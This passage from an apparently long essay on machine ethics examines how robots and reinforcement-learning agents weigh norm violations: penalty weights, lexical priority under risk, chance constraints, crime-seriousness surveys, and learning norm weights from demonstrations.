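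Another case study in the same paper makes it even harder to read the penalties as measures of severity. The merchant must again stay out of dangerous areas, but if bandits attack it there, it must now give up its goods instead of fighting or fleeing. The penalty for refusing to give up the goods is 67.7. The penalty for entering a dangerous area falls from 57.5 to 2.9, even though the rule against it has not changed, probably because a merchant that expects to lose its goods there has little to gain by going. Neufeld and colleagues also forced the merchant to move towards the market, which removed the option of staying at home.

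The largest penalty in the three case studies, 88.1, is for taking wood from a tree when this is forbidden. The merchant earns its rewards by gathering resources, so it has a strong incentive to break this norm. After 15 steps, a new permission lets it take wood if it has none, and the program cancels the penalty with a reward of the same size.

### How a finite penalty can imitate strict priority

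A finite penalty can guarantee strict priority in a finite problem, because the possible gains from the task are limited and the penalty can be set to exceed them. The battery set a similar limit on the energy a robot could spend on carrying a wounded person. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues proved in 2023 that, in any finite problem, some set of positive weights leads the agent to a policy that respects a given strict order.

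For two objectives, their formula is the one we used for the hospital robot. The weight on the more important objective must exceed the largest value of this ratio, over all starting states and all policies that do worse on that objective:

(task value gained by choosing the worse policy) / (ethical value lost by choosing it)

A finite problem has a finite number of states and a finite number of policies that always take the same action in the same state. The gain in the numerator therefore has a maximum, and the loss in the denominator has a smallest value above zero. The ratio cannot exceed the largest gain divided by the smallest loss, so some finite weight is high enough. With more than two values, the designer can combine the lower ones into a single objective and repeat the step.

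The argument can fail when the robot has infinitely many options. Suppose the hospital robot passes a sleeping patient and can drive faster than a silent crawl by any amount s. This saves s units of time and causes s² units of disturbance. Strict priority for the patient's sleep requires s = 0. But if disturbance has a weight of w, the robot maximizes s − w × s², which is highest at s = 1 / (2w). With a weight of 50, it drives 0.01 faster than a silent crawl, and no finite weight reduces the extra speed to zero. If the motor can only change speed in steps of 0.1, however, any weight above 10 keeps the robot at a silent crawl.

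A weight that imitates strict priority in one finite problem may also fail in another. With a weight of 0.34, the hospital robot behaves correctly in the corridor with the ordinary cabinet. If the hospital then buys steel cabinets, destroying the laptop has a utility of −80.34 and delaying the nurse −8.4, so the robot stops in the doorway. A robot that compared severities first would still swerve, however much damage that caused.

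Computing a separate penalty for each norm creates another problem. Suppose the hospital robot's designer ranks the norm against knocking people down highest, followed by the norm against delaying staff and then the norm against destroying property. The method of Neufeld and colleagues would then compute the smallest penalties that make the robot swerve into the original cabinet. Apart from the tiny margins that prevent ties, these are 0 for the laptop, 3 for the nurse and 6 for the visitor. Without the margins, all three options would have a utility of −8, so the robot chooses the cabinet only because of them.

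These penalties make the robot choose the best option, but they give the other two equal utility. If something blocks the cabinet, the robot is indifferent between delaying the nurse and knocking the visitor down, even though the designer ranked these wrongs. The designer would have avoided this by including the blocked cabinet among the robot's possible starting situations, since a slightly larger penalty for knocking the visitor down breaks the tie. The penalties reliably preserve the designer's ranking only in the situations for which the designer computed them.

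The obvious precaution is to choose a weight far above the minimum. In the garbage game, any weight above 0.7 makes the trip to the bin optimal, whether it is 0.71 or 710. The agent's optimal behaviour therefore shows only that the penalty is above a threshold, which is another reason not to treat the penalty's size as a measure of severity.

Researchers nevertheless look for the smallest penalty that works. Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues (2023) assume that ethical rewards cost the designer something to provide. *Integrating Reason-Based Moral Decision-Making in the Reinforcement Learning Architecture* (2025) describes the aim as interfering as little as possible with the agent's learning. These reasons for keeping the penalty small are unrelated to how serious a wrong is.

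### Larger problems

These guarantees require a lot of computation. Finding the merchant's two penalties took about two and a half hours on one processor core. The 2023 paper measured how the time grows with the number of values, using artificial grids with one dimension for each value and seven positions in each dimension. The algorithm took about 6 seconds with four values, 49 seconds with five, 12 minutes with six and almost five hours with seven. With more than seven values, nearly all the grids tested took more than ten hours. Almost all of this time goes into computing the convex hull. If the designer only changes the order of the values, the program can reuse the hull and find new weights almost immediately.

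The merchant also learns by storing a separate estimate for every combination of state and action, which is impractical in complex environments. According to Neufeld and colleagues, a major next step is deep reinforcement learning, in which a neural network produces these estimates. *An approximate embedding for designing ethical reinforcement learning environments* (Mayoral-Macau, Rodriguez-Soto and colleagues, 2025) uses this method for a single moral value, in a game with more than 10⁶⁴ states.

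In their game, five agents gather apples and each needs 40 to survive. Efficient agents succeed in 85% of their attempts to pick up an apple and inefficient ones in 15%, so the inefficient agents depend on donations to a shared box. An agent receives an ethical reward of 0.7 for donating an apple it doesn't need and −1 for taking an apple it doesn't need from the box.

The agents first learn a reference policy from an algorithm that gives ethics strict priority over gathering. The program then looks for a weight between 0 and 10 by repeatedly halving the interval. At each trial weight, it trains the agents on the combined reward and checks whether they behave about as ethically as under the reference policy. This method avoids computing the convex hull but loses the guarantee, because neural networks may not find the best policy and the check allows some error.

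The computed weights worked well in both versions of the game that Mayoral-Macau and colleagues tried. Compared with no ethical reward, they raised the share of games in which all five agents survived from 10% to 100% when two agents were efficient, and from 66% to 98% when four were. Weights of 5 or more reduced the agents' own returns and made them only marginally more ethical. In *Environment-Centered Design of Ethical Environments*, Mayoral-Macau (2025) plans to extend this work to environments realistic enough to train agents for real-world use.

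The two versions used the same ethical rewards but needed different weights, about 2.5 with two efficient agents and 1.72 with four. The penalty for taking an apple one doesn't need is therefore about 2.5 in one version and 1.72 in the other. The search for the weight tests only whether the agents learn to behave ethically enough, so the larger penalty doesn't show that the theft is worse. One could still argue that it is worse in the first version, where three agents depend on the box instead of one.

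## Can some wrongs outrank all others when outcomes are uncertain?

A large enough gain can outweigh any penalty, however large, so Scheutz wants to keep acts such as killing a person out of the comparison altogether. His phrase for this, that rights trump utility, goes back to the legal philosopher Ronald Dworkin. As Martin Smith (2025) explains in *How to Model Lexical Priority*, Dworkin held that nobody may infringe an individual's rights to gain general benefits for society or to spare it burdens.

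For a robot, this could mean at least three things:

- A hard constraint removes every action that would violate the right before the robot compares utilities.
- Lexical priority ranks options in a fixed order, as a dictionary sorts words by their first letter before looking at the second. The robot compares violations of the right first and considers everything else only to break ties.
- Infinite disvalue keeps the ordinary utility function but gives a violation a utility of minus infinity, which no finite benefit can offset.

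Scheutz's wording fits a hard constraint, but the card-game metaphor of a trump fits lexical priority better, because a high trump beats a low one.

The three rules agree when the robot knows the outcome of each action and at least one action respects the right. If people have a right not to be injured, the hospital robot with failing brakes spares the visitor under all three. The rules diverge once every option carries some chance of injury.

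### Why one number is sometimes not enough

The economist Gérard Debreu showed in 1954 that some lexical orderings have no ordinary utility function, even when every outcome is certain. For example, suppose a robot driving past a sleeping patient can make any level of noise from 0 to 1, and can take a short or a long route at each level. Quiet has lexical priority, so less noise is always better and the shorter route only breaks ties.

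If a utility function represented this ordering, the short route would have a higher utility than the long one at each noise level, with a gap between the two numbers. The gaps for different noise levels could not overlap, because both routes at the quieter level must have higher utilities than both routes at the louder one. Every gap contains a fraction, such as 3/7, so each noise level would have a fraction of its own. But all the fractions fit into one endless list, and Georg Cantor proved that no list contains all the numbers between 0 and 1. There are therefore more noise levels than fractions, so no utility function can represent this ordering.

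A motor with a fixed number of speeds avoids this problem, because the number of options is then finite.

The problem returns under uncertainty because a probability can take any value between 0 and 1. Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem depends on a condition called continuity. Suppose that nothing going wrong is better than losing a laptop, which is better than injuring a visitor. Continuity then requires some chance of injury at which a gamble between the best and worst outcomes is exactly as good as losing the laptop for certain. If avoiding injuries has lexical priority, no such chance exists, because the gamble is worse than losing the laptop at any chance of injury above zero and better at zero. The method that placed the household robot's injury at 6 on a scale relies on finding that chance, so it would not work here.

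Scholars disagree about whether a reasonable agent must accept continuity. Its defenders point out that people who say they would never risk their lives for $10 still cross the street to pick up a $10 bill, although a car might kill them. Deontologists hold that some acts are wrong even when they lead to better results, and Lazar, in *Duty and Doubt*, thinks they could plausibly reject continuity.

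Rejecting continuity does not mean giving up numbers. The mathematician Melvin Hausner worked out in 1954 how to replace a single utility with an ordered list of utilities. Preferences that satisfy von Neumann and Morgenstern's other conditions can be represented in this way. The robot calculates an expected utility for each place in the list:

EU(action) = (expected utility in place 1, expected utility in place 2, …)

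The robot then compares actions by the first number in each list, and goes on to the next only if there is a tie. In Smith's example, a death has a utility of (−1, 0) and a mild headache has (0, −1). A million headaches come to (0, −1,000,000), which still ranks above one death. Two deaths come to (−2, 0), which ranks below one death, whereas a utility of minus infinity could not distinguish the two. The numbers in one position show how much worse one wrong is than another, but no amount in a later position can outweigh a difference in an earlier one.

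### A one-in-a-thousand chance of injury

Suppose the visitor has seen the hospital robot coming and is stepping aside, so driving on has only a 0.001 probability of knocking the visitor down. The other two outcomes are still certain. We keep the same severity scores and give them a weight of 0.5, high enough to make the robot destroy the laptop when a collision is certain. Driving on now has an expected utility of −2 − 0.5 × 50 × 0.001 = −2.025.

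| Option | One number | Infinite disvalue for injury | List: injury, everything else |
|---|---|---|---|
| Destroy the laptop | −8.5 | −8.5 | (0, −8.5) |
| Delay the nurse | −10 | −10 | (0, −10) |
| Drive on | −2.025 | −∞ | (−0.001, −2) |

The robot drives on if it uses one number. If it uses the list, it rules out driving on, the only option that risks injury, and destroys the laptop because that costs less than the delay.

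The robot with one number is less cautious than one might expect from its weight. It would keep driving until the chance of hitting the visitor reached 26%, where −2 − 25 × 0.26 = −8.5. A higher weight lowers this limit, but never below 2%, because a 2% chance of an injury with a severity of 50 has a severity of 1, the same as destroying the laptop. A designer who thinks saving a laptop cannot justify a 1% chance of injury has to raise the severity score of the injury itself.

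The robot with the list has the opposite fault. It would destroy the laptop, or even a thousand laptops, to avoid a one-in-a-billion chance of injury. Suppose the probability of hurting somebody is 0.001 if it drives on, 0.0011 if it swerves and 0.0012 if it stops in the doorway. The robot would drive on, but if a new sensor reading raised the first estimate to 0.00111, it would swerve. Estimated probabilities are hardly ever exactly equal, so the second place in the list would almost never affect the choice, and the robot would in effect ignore the laptop, the nurse and its own costs.

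### Three problems with risk

Critics of absolute moral rules cite cases like these. Chad Lee-Stronach defends such rules in *Morality, Uncertainty*. There and in earlier work, he examines three problems they face under risk. All an agent's options may be equally permissible, tiny probabilities may rule out ordinary actions, and judging several risks separately may lead to a verdict that conflicts with judging them together.

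If a wrong has a utility of minus infinity, all options that risk it are equally permissible. Smith describes a doctor who can choose among three drugs for a disease that is fatal if left untreated. The drugs have a 20% chance, a 1% chance and a tiny chance of killing the patient. The doctor should obviously choose the third, but minus infinity multiplied by any positive probability is still minus infinity, so all three drugs have the same expected utility. The hospital robot would face the same problem if all its options carried some chance of injury. Representing utility as a list of numbers solves this problem. If a death counts as −1 in the first position on the list, the drugs' expected values in that position are −0.2, −0.01 and a number just below zero, so the doctor chooses the third.

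Even with lists, tiny probabilities can rule out ordinary actions. Most people would drive to the pharmacy to get painkillers for a friend's headache, although there is a very small chance of killing somebody on the way. Under strict lexical priority, they must let the friend suffer. The jurist Thomas Starkie held in 1824 that it is always wrong to convict an innocent person deliberately, however many guilty people one might also convict. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, any large system of criminal justice is almost certain to convict some innocent people. If avoiding every risk of convicting an innocent person had strict priority, the courts would have to close.

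A hard constraint also needs a rule about probabilities. Lee-Stronach observes that if it forbids any action that might violate a right, it forbids almost everything. But people are never certain what their actions will lead to, so a constraint that applies only to certain violations forbids almost nothing. One compromise is a threshold, such as forbidding any action with more than a 0.1% chance of killing an innocent person. Critics object that 0.1% is no better justified than 0.2% or 0.01%.

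Jackson and Michael Smith (2006), in *Absolutist Moral Theories and Uncertainty*, raise a more serious objection to thresholds. Two skiers are each about to set off an avalanche that will kill ten people, and the only way to save either group is to shoot the skier responsible. It is right to shoot a skier who means to kill, but absolutely forbidden to shoot one who is unaware of the danger. Suppose each skier has a 6% chance of being innocent, independently of the other, and the threshold forbids an action only if the chance of killing an innocent skier is above 10%. Each shot is then permissible. But the chance that at least one skier is innocent is 1 − 0.94 × 0.94 = 11.6%, so shooting both is forbidden.

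One could reply that only single actions need to stay below the threshold. The marksman may then shoot both skiers with two bullets. But if there is only one bullet and it can pass through both skiers, killing them is a single action with an 11.6% risk, which is forbidden. It is hard to believe that the number of bullets matters morally.

Ron Aboodi, Adi Borer and David Enoch propose applying the threshold to each potential victim separately. Each skier's risk of being wrongly shot is 6%, so shooting both is permissible, whether with one bullet or two. This solves the skier case, but Michael Huemer and others point out that the problem returns when an agent imposes several risks on the same person. Huemer also objects that the proposal favours spreading risk widely. With a 1% threshold, it would permit exposing each of a thousand people to a 0.9% risk of death, with nine expected deaths,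 but forbid exposing one person to a 1.1% risk.

### Ignoring small risks

Smith develops a version of Lee-Stronach's earlier approach, which combined ordered lists with a threshold for ignoring improbable outcomes. The agent leaves out any outcome whose probability is below the threshold, adjusts the remaining probabilities so that they add up to 1, and then compares the lists. If the hospital robot's threshold is 0.002, it leaves out the collision, so driving on becomes (0, −2) and ranks first. A collision that was certain to happen would still rank below the loss of any number of laptops.

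A threshold removes the problem of tiny probabilities, but the robot's choice then depends on how finely the designer divides the outcomes. Suppose the threshold is 0.0006. A collision with a probability of 0.001 counts, so the robot swerves. But if the designer distinguishes collisions with the visitor's left leg from collisions with the right, each may have a probability of 0.0005, and the robot ignores both and drives on. Lazar raises the same objection to thresholds. In Lazar's example, a firefighter may ignore improbable changes in the weather, but can divide any such change into ever smaller possibilities.

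Smith shows that dividing outcomes can make expected utility impossible to calculate. Suppose you could give a friend with a headache one of ten million pills that look alike, ten of which are poisoned. You ignore any outcome with a chance below one in five million. If all ten poisonings count as one outcome, you must consider it, because its chance is one in a million. If each poisoned pill counts as a separate outcome, each has a chance of one in ten million, and you may ignore them all. But if you also count each harmless pill separately, you ignore every possible outcome and have nothing left from which to calculate expected utility.

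Lee-Stronach proposes ignoring an outcome only if it is much less probable than the action's most probable outcome, so at least one outcome always remains. But Smith shows that dividing outcomes more finely can still change which ones count, and therefore change the verdict.

Smith's own solution is to measure small risks by how abnormal an outcome would be, meaning how much explanation it would need if it happened. If a sober driver in a working car killed somebody on the way to the pharmacy, we would want to know how it happened. If a pill picked at random turned out to be poisoned, and we knew that the pile contained poisoned pills, nothing more would need explaining. The driver may therefore ignore the risk, but the person handing out pills may not, even if only one in a billion is poisoned. Smith answers the argument about the $10 bill in the same way. Being hit by a car while crossing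 the street would need explaining, but losing a lottery with one's life as the stake would not.

Smith ranks outcomes by abnormality, with 0 for normal outcomes and higher numbers for those that need more explanation. An outcome that can come about in several ways is only as abnormal as the most normal of them. Dividing an outcome therefore leaves at least one part that is no more abnormal than the whole. This prevents the collapse, and Smith proves that beyond some level of detail, further division doesn't change the verdicts.

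This distinction seems sensible for the hospital robot. If its brakes are sound, hitting a visitor would need an explanation, such as a faulty sensor, so the robot could ignore the risk on its ordinary rounds. Once the robot knows that its brakes are failing, a collision needs no further explanation, and the robot has to count even a 0.001 chance of one.

But an outcome can be both abnormal and probable, in which case the robot would be allowed to ignore a likely injury. Smith calls this possibility "troubling" and leaves a full treatment for later, but suggests a stricter threshold when the stakes are high. A designer would also need a source for the rankings, since accident statistics show how often collisions happen but not how much explanation they need.

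### Keeping one number

Another group of replies keeps a single utility function but changes what goes into it. Lazar argues that deontologists can treat a constraint as a strong reason that applies to the agent's own conduct, and weight it by the probability of breaching it. The agent can then compare all the available actions, and tiny risks count for very little. There is also no threshold, so the skiers case creates no conflict. If the benefits and harms of the two shots add up, and each shot is worth taking, then both are worth taking together.

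The drawback is that constraints are no longer absolute. If each prevented headache adds the same amount of value, preventing enough headaches will outweigh any finite penalty for a death. Lee-Stronach proves more generally that a theory cannot both have absolute constraints and maximize expected moral value if each consideration contributes the same amount whatever else is at stake.

Lazar and Lee-Stronach (2019), in *Axiological absolutism and risk*, examine how a view that puts a life above any number of headaches can be applied under risk. Their solution, which others have also defended, is to have each additional lesser consideration add less than the one before, so that the total never exceeds a limit, and to place the higher consideration beyond that limit. In an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, the value of saving any number of lives never exceeds 100, and killing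 an innocent person has a utility of −1000. Killing someone for certain is then never worthwhile, but a risk of up to 10% of doing so can be, if it saves enough people. More serious constraints can have larger negative numbers, so this function can represent severity while keeping an absolute ban on killing someone for certain.

The limit distorts other choices. Smith gives a version in which one headache has a utility of −1, two have −1.5, three have −1.75 and so on, with a death at −2. Suppose we must choose between giving five people headaches for certain and tossing a coin, where heads means no headaches and tails means 100. Five headaches have a utility of −1.94, while the coin toss has an expected utility of about −1. Maximizing expected utility therefore means tossing the coin, although this causes 50 headaches on average rather than five. It is also hard to justify to the fifth person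 that their headache counts only a sixteenth as much as the first person's.

Lee-Stronach's defence is that the value of doing good depends on not doing wrong. If somebody tortures a child to make society happier, he argues, the happiness gives the act little or no moral value. Complete dependence supports an ordered list, and partial dependence supports a limit. His argument is a good reason to discount benefits that come from wrongdoing, but a weaker reason to give the fifth headache less weight than the first, since both come from the same act.

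Lazar's approach also raises the question of whether a risky act can be wrong even if nobody gets hurt. Suppose the hospital robot drives on with a 20% chance of hitting the visitor and misses. Its utility function gives this outcome the same value as if there had been no danger. Deontologists may say that the robot's designer has wronged the visitor by exposing them to the risk. Lazar holds that breaching some duties is worse when the agent thought a breach more likely, because taking a greater risk shows less respect for the victim. He would build this into the utilities, but expected utility theory requires the utility of an outcome to be independent of its probability. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives this as a reason some philosophers doubt that any such theory can capture constraints. A designer can at least add a separate penalty for exposing somebody to a serious risk,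 which applies whether or not the robot hits them.

### Capping the probability of a violation

Engineers often use a simpler compromise, known as a chance constraint:

Maximize expected ordinary utility, provided that the probability of a violation is at most the cap.

With a cap of 0.01 on injuries, the hospital robot may drive on, and it does because that best serves its other goals. With a cap of 0.0005, it destroys the laptop. The robot needs no number for the severity of an injury, and an inspector can easily understand and test the rule.

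The cap divides risks into acceptable and unacceptable and ignores the differences within each group. A robot with a cap of 0.01 has no reason to spend even one second reducing the chance of injury from 0.009 to 0.0001. A single cap on injuries also treats a bruise and a death alike. The designer can set a lower cap for worse injuries, but the size of a cap reflects more than severity. A hospital may set a very low cap on blocked fire exits because robots can easily avoid blocking them, and a higher one on collisions because corridors are crowded.

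A cap cannot be converted into a fixed severity score either, because the same cap corresponds to very different penalties in different situations. At a risk of exactly 0.001, driving on leaves the robot 6.5 units better off than destroying the laptop, before counting the injury. A penalty of 6,500 for an injury would cancel this advantage, since 0.001 × 6,500 = 6.5. If the cabinet is the steel one and something blocks the doorway, the advantage rises to 78.5 and the penalty has to be 78,500.

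The designer must also decide what the cap applies to, such as a single trip or a whole year. If each trip carries a 0.001 chance of injury, the chance of at least one injury in 1,000 trips is 1 − 0.999¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 63%. A cap on each trip can therefore permit a series of trips that a yearly cap would forbid, as in the skier problem. But under a yearly cap, a robot that had used most of its allowance by December would have to stop working or become far more cautious than it was in January, even though its passengers and patients would be no more vulnerable.

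The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes keeping the chance of ever harming an innocent person below a fixed limit as unworkable for large institutions. It cites Sven Ove Hansson's alternative, which accepts a risk to a person only if the risk is part of a fair system of risk-taking that works to that person's advantage. For example, patients who are put at risk by delivery robots in a hospital corridor may also get their medicine sooner. Hansson's condition addresses who bears the risk, which a fixed limit leaves out, but it does not determine which of two emergency manoeuvres a robot should choose.

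### When every option breaches a constraint

In an emergency, every option may exceed the cap. Suppose the chance of injuring someone is 0.3 if the robot drives on, 0.05 if it swerves and 0.01 if it stops in the doorway, and the cap is 0.001. A hard constraint excludes all three options and gives the robot no reason to prefer 0.01 to 0.3, so the robot again needs a fallback.

Lee-Stronach proves that this is a general weakness of constraints that judge each action without regard to the alternatives. He assumes that if one act is less wrongful than another and otherwise just as good, then only the less wrongful act is permissible when the agent has to choose between them. Such a constraint cannot satisfy both this condition and his other requirements, because it treats the two acts alike once both exceed the threshold. Its defenders can insist that the agent faces a moral dilemma and will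 do wrong either way, but even if they are right, the robot still has to choose between moving and staying where it is.

They could also let the threshold vary, so that it always lies just above the lowest risk available. The robot would then stop in the doorway. But as Lee-Stronach notes, setting a threshold that depends on the other options amounts to comparing them. In practice, a designer can keep the cap for normal operation and program the robot to minimize the probability of injury when it cannot meet the cap. This gives avoiding injuries lexical priority only in emergencies, so the robot does not have to sacrifice everything else to reduce tiny risks during normal operation.

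Minimizing the probability of injury is enough if all the possible injuries are equally serious. If the robot can either run over somebody's foot with a probability of 0.02 or crush somebody's chest with a probability of 0.01, it also needs to know how much worse the chest injury is. The number of victims matters too. If a robot is certain to kill either one person or three, a rule that excludes killing from the comparison gives it no reason to spare the three. An ordered list does, because its first entry is −1 for one death and −3 for three.

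## Where would the numbers for severity come from?

The hospital robot's severity scores of 1, 10 and 50 are invented. A real designer would need a source for such numbers, such as surveys, people's behavior or a language model. But severity can be measured only if some wrongs are more serious than others, which a few philosophers have denied.

### Does wrongness have degrees?

Some Stoics thought that all moral mistakes are equal, because a person who makes a small mistake fails to act correctly just as surely as a person who makes a large one. Another argument is that an act is wrong if it is not permitted, and since an act is either permitted or not, it cannot be more or less wrong.

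The philosopher Thomas Hurka (2019), in *More Seriously Wrong, More Importantly Right*, concedes that an act is either wrong or not, but argues that wrong acts can still be more or less serious. He compares wrongness to being over six feet tall. People who are six feet one and six feet ten are both over six feet, but the second is over by much more. Similarly, the properties that make an act wrong can be stronger or weaker. Hurka takes these strengths from the theory of W. D. Ross, in which duties such as keeping promises and not harming people each have a certain force, and we weigh them against each other when they conflict.

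Not every moral theory has such strengths. One of Kant's tests is whether we can conceive of everyone acting on the same principle. The answer is yes or no, so on a straightforward reading, a lying promise to have lunch is as serious as murder. Other theories build exceptions into their duties, such as "never kill an innocent person unless this saves at least twenty lives". They can rank killing above promise-breaking, but Hurka counts it against them that they cannot rank a doctor's killing one patient to save two others as worse than killing one to save five.

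Some consequentialists go further than Hurka. Norcross (2006) argues that consequentialists should evaluate acts only in terms that come in degrees, and Sinhababu (2018), in *Scalar Consequentialism the Right Way*, holds that rightness and wrongness themselves vary on a continuous scale. A robot's designer needs some ranking of the forbidden acts, but can leave open whether "wrong" has degrees.

Hurka also thinks that our intuitions give us more than a ranking of duties. He believes we can say that the duty not to murder is more than ten times as strong as the duty not to break a promise. Ross's theory needs such numbers anyway, to multiply a duty's strength by the probability of fulfilling it and to add up several duties that favour the same act.

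### What makes one wrong more serious than another?

Agreeing on the strength of every duty would not settle how serious each wrong is, because a wrong act may also fulfil a duty. On what Hurka calls the absolute strength view, only the strength of the violated duty counts. On the gap view, we subtract the strength of the fulfilled duty from that of the violated one. He also considers a mixed view that gives some weight to both measures. The table applies all three views to his example of two acts, with equal weights for the mixed view.

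| | Violates a duty of strength | Fulfils a duty of strength | Absolute strength | Gap | Mixed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| First act | 10 | 6 | 10 | 4 | 7 |
| Second act | 6 | 1 | 6 | 5 | 5.5 |

The first act is more serious on the absolute strength and mixed views, and the second on the gap view.

The gap view seems right when somebody does too little good. Suppose a person could save ten people from drowning but saves only six, to avoid missing the start of a television show. If we considered only the duty to save ten, this would be as bad as saving nobody. But the gap view seems too lenient when somebody breaks a constraint. If a surgeon kills a homeless man and uses his organs to save five patients, the five lives hardly reduce the surgeon's guilt. The gap view also has an odd result in dilemmas. Agamemnon's duty not to kill his daughter and his duty to let the Greek fleet sail are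 equally strong, so the gap between them is zero and killing her would not be a serious wrong.

The absolute strength view has the opposite problem. If killing an innocent person is permissible only when it saves at least 20 lives, then on this view killing one to save 19 is as serious as killing one to save nobody. Hurka therefore prefers the mixed view for constraints. In his example, killing one person to save five is as serious as failing to save 20 people on the absolute strength view, 15 on the gap view and 17.5 on the mixed view. He admits he has no decisive argument against using the gap view everywhere.

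The choice between these views affects how a designer can use the scores. A fixed score for each type of act, such as 50 for knocking somebody down, measures absolute strength. If the robot's utility function also has a term for the people an act saves, it needs fixed scores, because gap scores would count those people twice. But if a designer asks people how serious a whole act is, their answers may already include a discount for the good it does.

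*Consequentialism with Wrongness Depending on the Difficulty of Doing Better* (Gustafsson, 2016) makes an act's wrongness depend on both how much value it loses and how hard it would have been to do better. If three acts have consequences worth 100, 99 and 0, the third seems more wrong than the second because it loses more value. If two people each let a stranger drown, they lose the same value, but the one who could have thrown a rope acts worse than the one who would have had to swim through a storm. It is unclear what would count as difficulty for a robot. If the designer measured difficulty by the robot's ordinary costs, replacing the wooden cabinet with a steel one would make it less wrong to knock the visitor down.

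### Asking the public about crimes

Criminal law has ready-made numbers in the form of prison sentences. In *Severity-Sensitive Robustness Analysis in Normative Systems*, Gasparini, Norman and colleagues warn against using these to measure severity. If a robbery typically brings six months in prison and a murder 25 years, that doesn't mean one murder is equivalent to 50 robberies. They propose only ranking violations by severity, and leaving some pairs unranked. This avoids false precision, but a robot would still need a way to choose between two unranked wrongs. Without numbers, it also couldn't weigh a small chance of one wrong against the certainty of another.

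Criminologists have tried to measure seriousness directly. In 1964, Thorsten Sellin and Marvin Wolfgang published a scale based on the judgements of university students, police officers and juvenile court judges in Philadelphia. They borrowed a technique called magnitude estimation from research on the perception of light and sound. The researcher assigns a number to one stimulus, and participants assign twice that number to a stimulus that seems twice as intense.

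*The National Survey of Crime Severity* (US Bureau of Justice Statistics, 1985) applied this technique to 204 offences, using a 1977 survey of 60,000 American adults. Interviewers told participants that stealing a bicycle from the street had a score of 10 and asked them to rate 25 other offences in comparison. The researchers combined the answers and expressed the severity of each offence as a multiple of the severity of stealing one dollar.

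| Offence | Score |
|---|---|
| Bombing a public building and killing 20 people | 72.1 |
| Bombing a public building and killing one person | 43.9 |
| Stabbing somebody to death | 35.7 |
| Bombing a public building and injuring nobody | 24.5 |
| Trying to shoot somebody dead with a gun that misfires | 16.4 |
| Stabbing somebody who then needs no medical treatment | 11.8 |
| Breaking into a home and stealing $1,000 | 9.6 |
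| Picking a pocket of $10 | 3.3 |
| Playing truant from school | 0.2 |

The researchers wanted to measure harm to victims and society, and argued that an offender's blameworthiness is separate. But their participants rated the gun that misfired, which hurt nobody, as more serious than a stabbing that drew blood. They apparently considered the offender's intent, as people do when they judge the cook who stirs in breadcrumbs believing they are peanuts. A recent review, *Measuring the public's perceptions of crime seriousness* (2025), notes that such surveys have often not included intent systematically.

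Some scores are hard to accept. A bombing that slightly injured one person scored 33.0, while one that slightly injured twenty scored 30.5. The researchers suggest this happened because no participant rated all 204 offences, so many saw only one of the two.

### Is a crime with a score of 20 twice as bad as one with 10?

The Bureau's report says that the public considers a crime with a score of 20 twice as serious as one with a score of 10. That follows only if participants judged ratios, as the instructions asked. Parton, Hansel and Stratton (1990) argue in *Measuring Crime Seriousness* that some of the results could have arisen even if as many as a quarter of participants did not judge ratios.

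Researchers also disagree about whether scores can be added. Two British studies asked people to compare one offence with two offences of the same type. In the first, with 286 participants, 32% judged two offences to be exactly twice as serious as one and 48% judged them less than twice as serious. In the second, with 222 participants, the figures were 18% and 75%. Charles Wellford and Michael Wiatrowski, however, found evidence that scores can be added. They had 118 students in Florida rate complicated crimes both as a whole and in parts, and the ratings of the whole crimes had a correlation of 0.97 with the sums of the parts. That correlation is high, but it leaves room for large errors in single cases. One crime scored 16.3 as a whole and 37.3 as the sum of its parts, relative to the least serious event.

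A later experiment with students at Johns Hopkins University helps explain such errors. Participants rated the seriousness of thefts, robberies and rapes in which the offender took between $5 and $10,000. The amount clearly affected ratings of simple theft, but it affected ratings of robbery less than half as much and ratings of rape hardly at all. A robot that added the same severity for a given sum of stolen money, whatever the crime, would therefore overstate the seriousness of the violent crimes.

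The survey's scores would also mislead a robot that has to choose under risk. Suppose it can either let a bomb kill one person for certain or take an action with a 40% chance of 20 deaths and a 60% chance that the bomb injures nobody. The certain death scores 43.9, while the gamble has an expected score of 0.4 × 72.1 + 0.6 × 24.5 = 43.5. The robot would gamble, although this causes eight deaths on average instead of one. Participants gave 20 deaths less than twice the score of a single death, which may accurately reflect their reactions to the descriptions. But they did not choose between gambles, and few would endorse the robot's choice.

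People in different places agree more about which crimes are worse than about how much worse they are. When 25 Norwegian students rated similar offences, their scores correlated at 0.90 with Canadian scores and 0.96 with those of Harvard students. But the Norwegians' scores rose faster as crimes became more serious. Where they rated one crime ten times as serious as another, the other groups rated it only about four times as serious, according to the fitted curves. In other studies, American prisoners and juvenile offenders also ranked crimes much as students did but disagreed with them about how much worse one crime was than another.

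A ranking that people agree on can also include judgements that a designer should reject. In the 1977 survey, being homeless with no visible means of support scored 0.3. Consensual sex between two men or two women scored 1.3, more than breaking a curfew or trespassing in somebody's garden. A robot with these scores would treat homelessness and gay sex as wrongs. The list also omits most of the wrongs a hospital robot might commit, since delaying a nurse or breaking a promise to a patient isn't usually a crime.

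### Learning weights from what people do

*Learning and Obeying Conflicting Norms in Stochastic Domains* (Kasenberg, 2018) gives two reasons for robots to learn norms instead of being programmed with them. There may be too many to program, and they vary between cultures and over time. A robot also has to learn which norms matter more, in case they conflict.

Kasenberg and Scheutz (2018), in *Inverse Norm Conflict Resolution*, propose a method for this that runs their earlier planner in reverse. The planner starts from a weight for each norm and finds the behaviour with the lowest violation cost. The new algorithm starts from a list of norms and examples of behaviour, and looks for the weights that best explain the examples. It works as follows:

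1. In each situation, it treats every action that the demonstrator took at least once as permissible, and gives all of these actions the same probability. If it never saw the demonstrator in a situation, it treats every action there as permissible.
2. It tries a set of weights and calculates the expected violation cost of each action. It then predicts that the demonstrator takes each action with a probability proportional to e^(−β × cost), where β is a large number. Actions with even slightly higher costs therefore become very unlikely.
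3. It measures how far the prediction is from the observed behaviour, adjusts the weights to reduce the difference, and repeats this until the weights settle.

The measure in the last step is relative entropy:

difference = sum, over the actions, of (observed probability × log(observed probability / predicted probability))

If the demonstrator always swerves and the current weights give swerving a probability of 0.5, the difference is log(1 / 0.5) = 0.69. If they give it a probability of 0.9, the difference falls to log(1 / 0.9) = 0.11.

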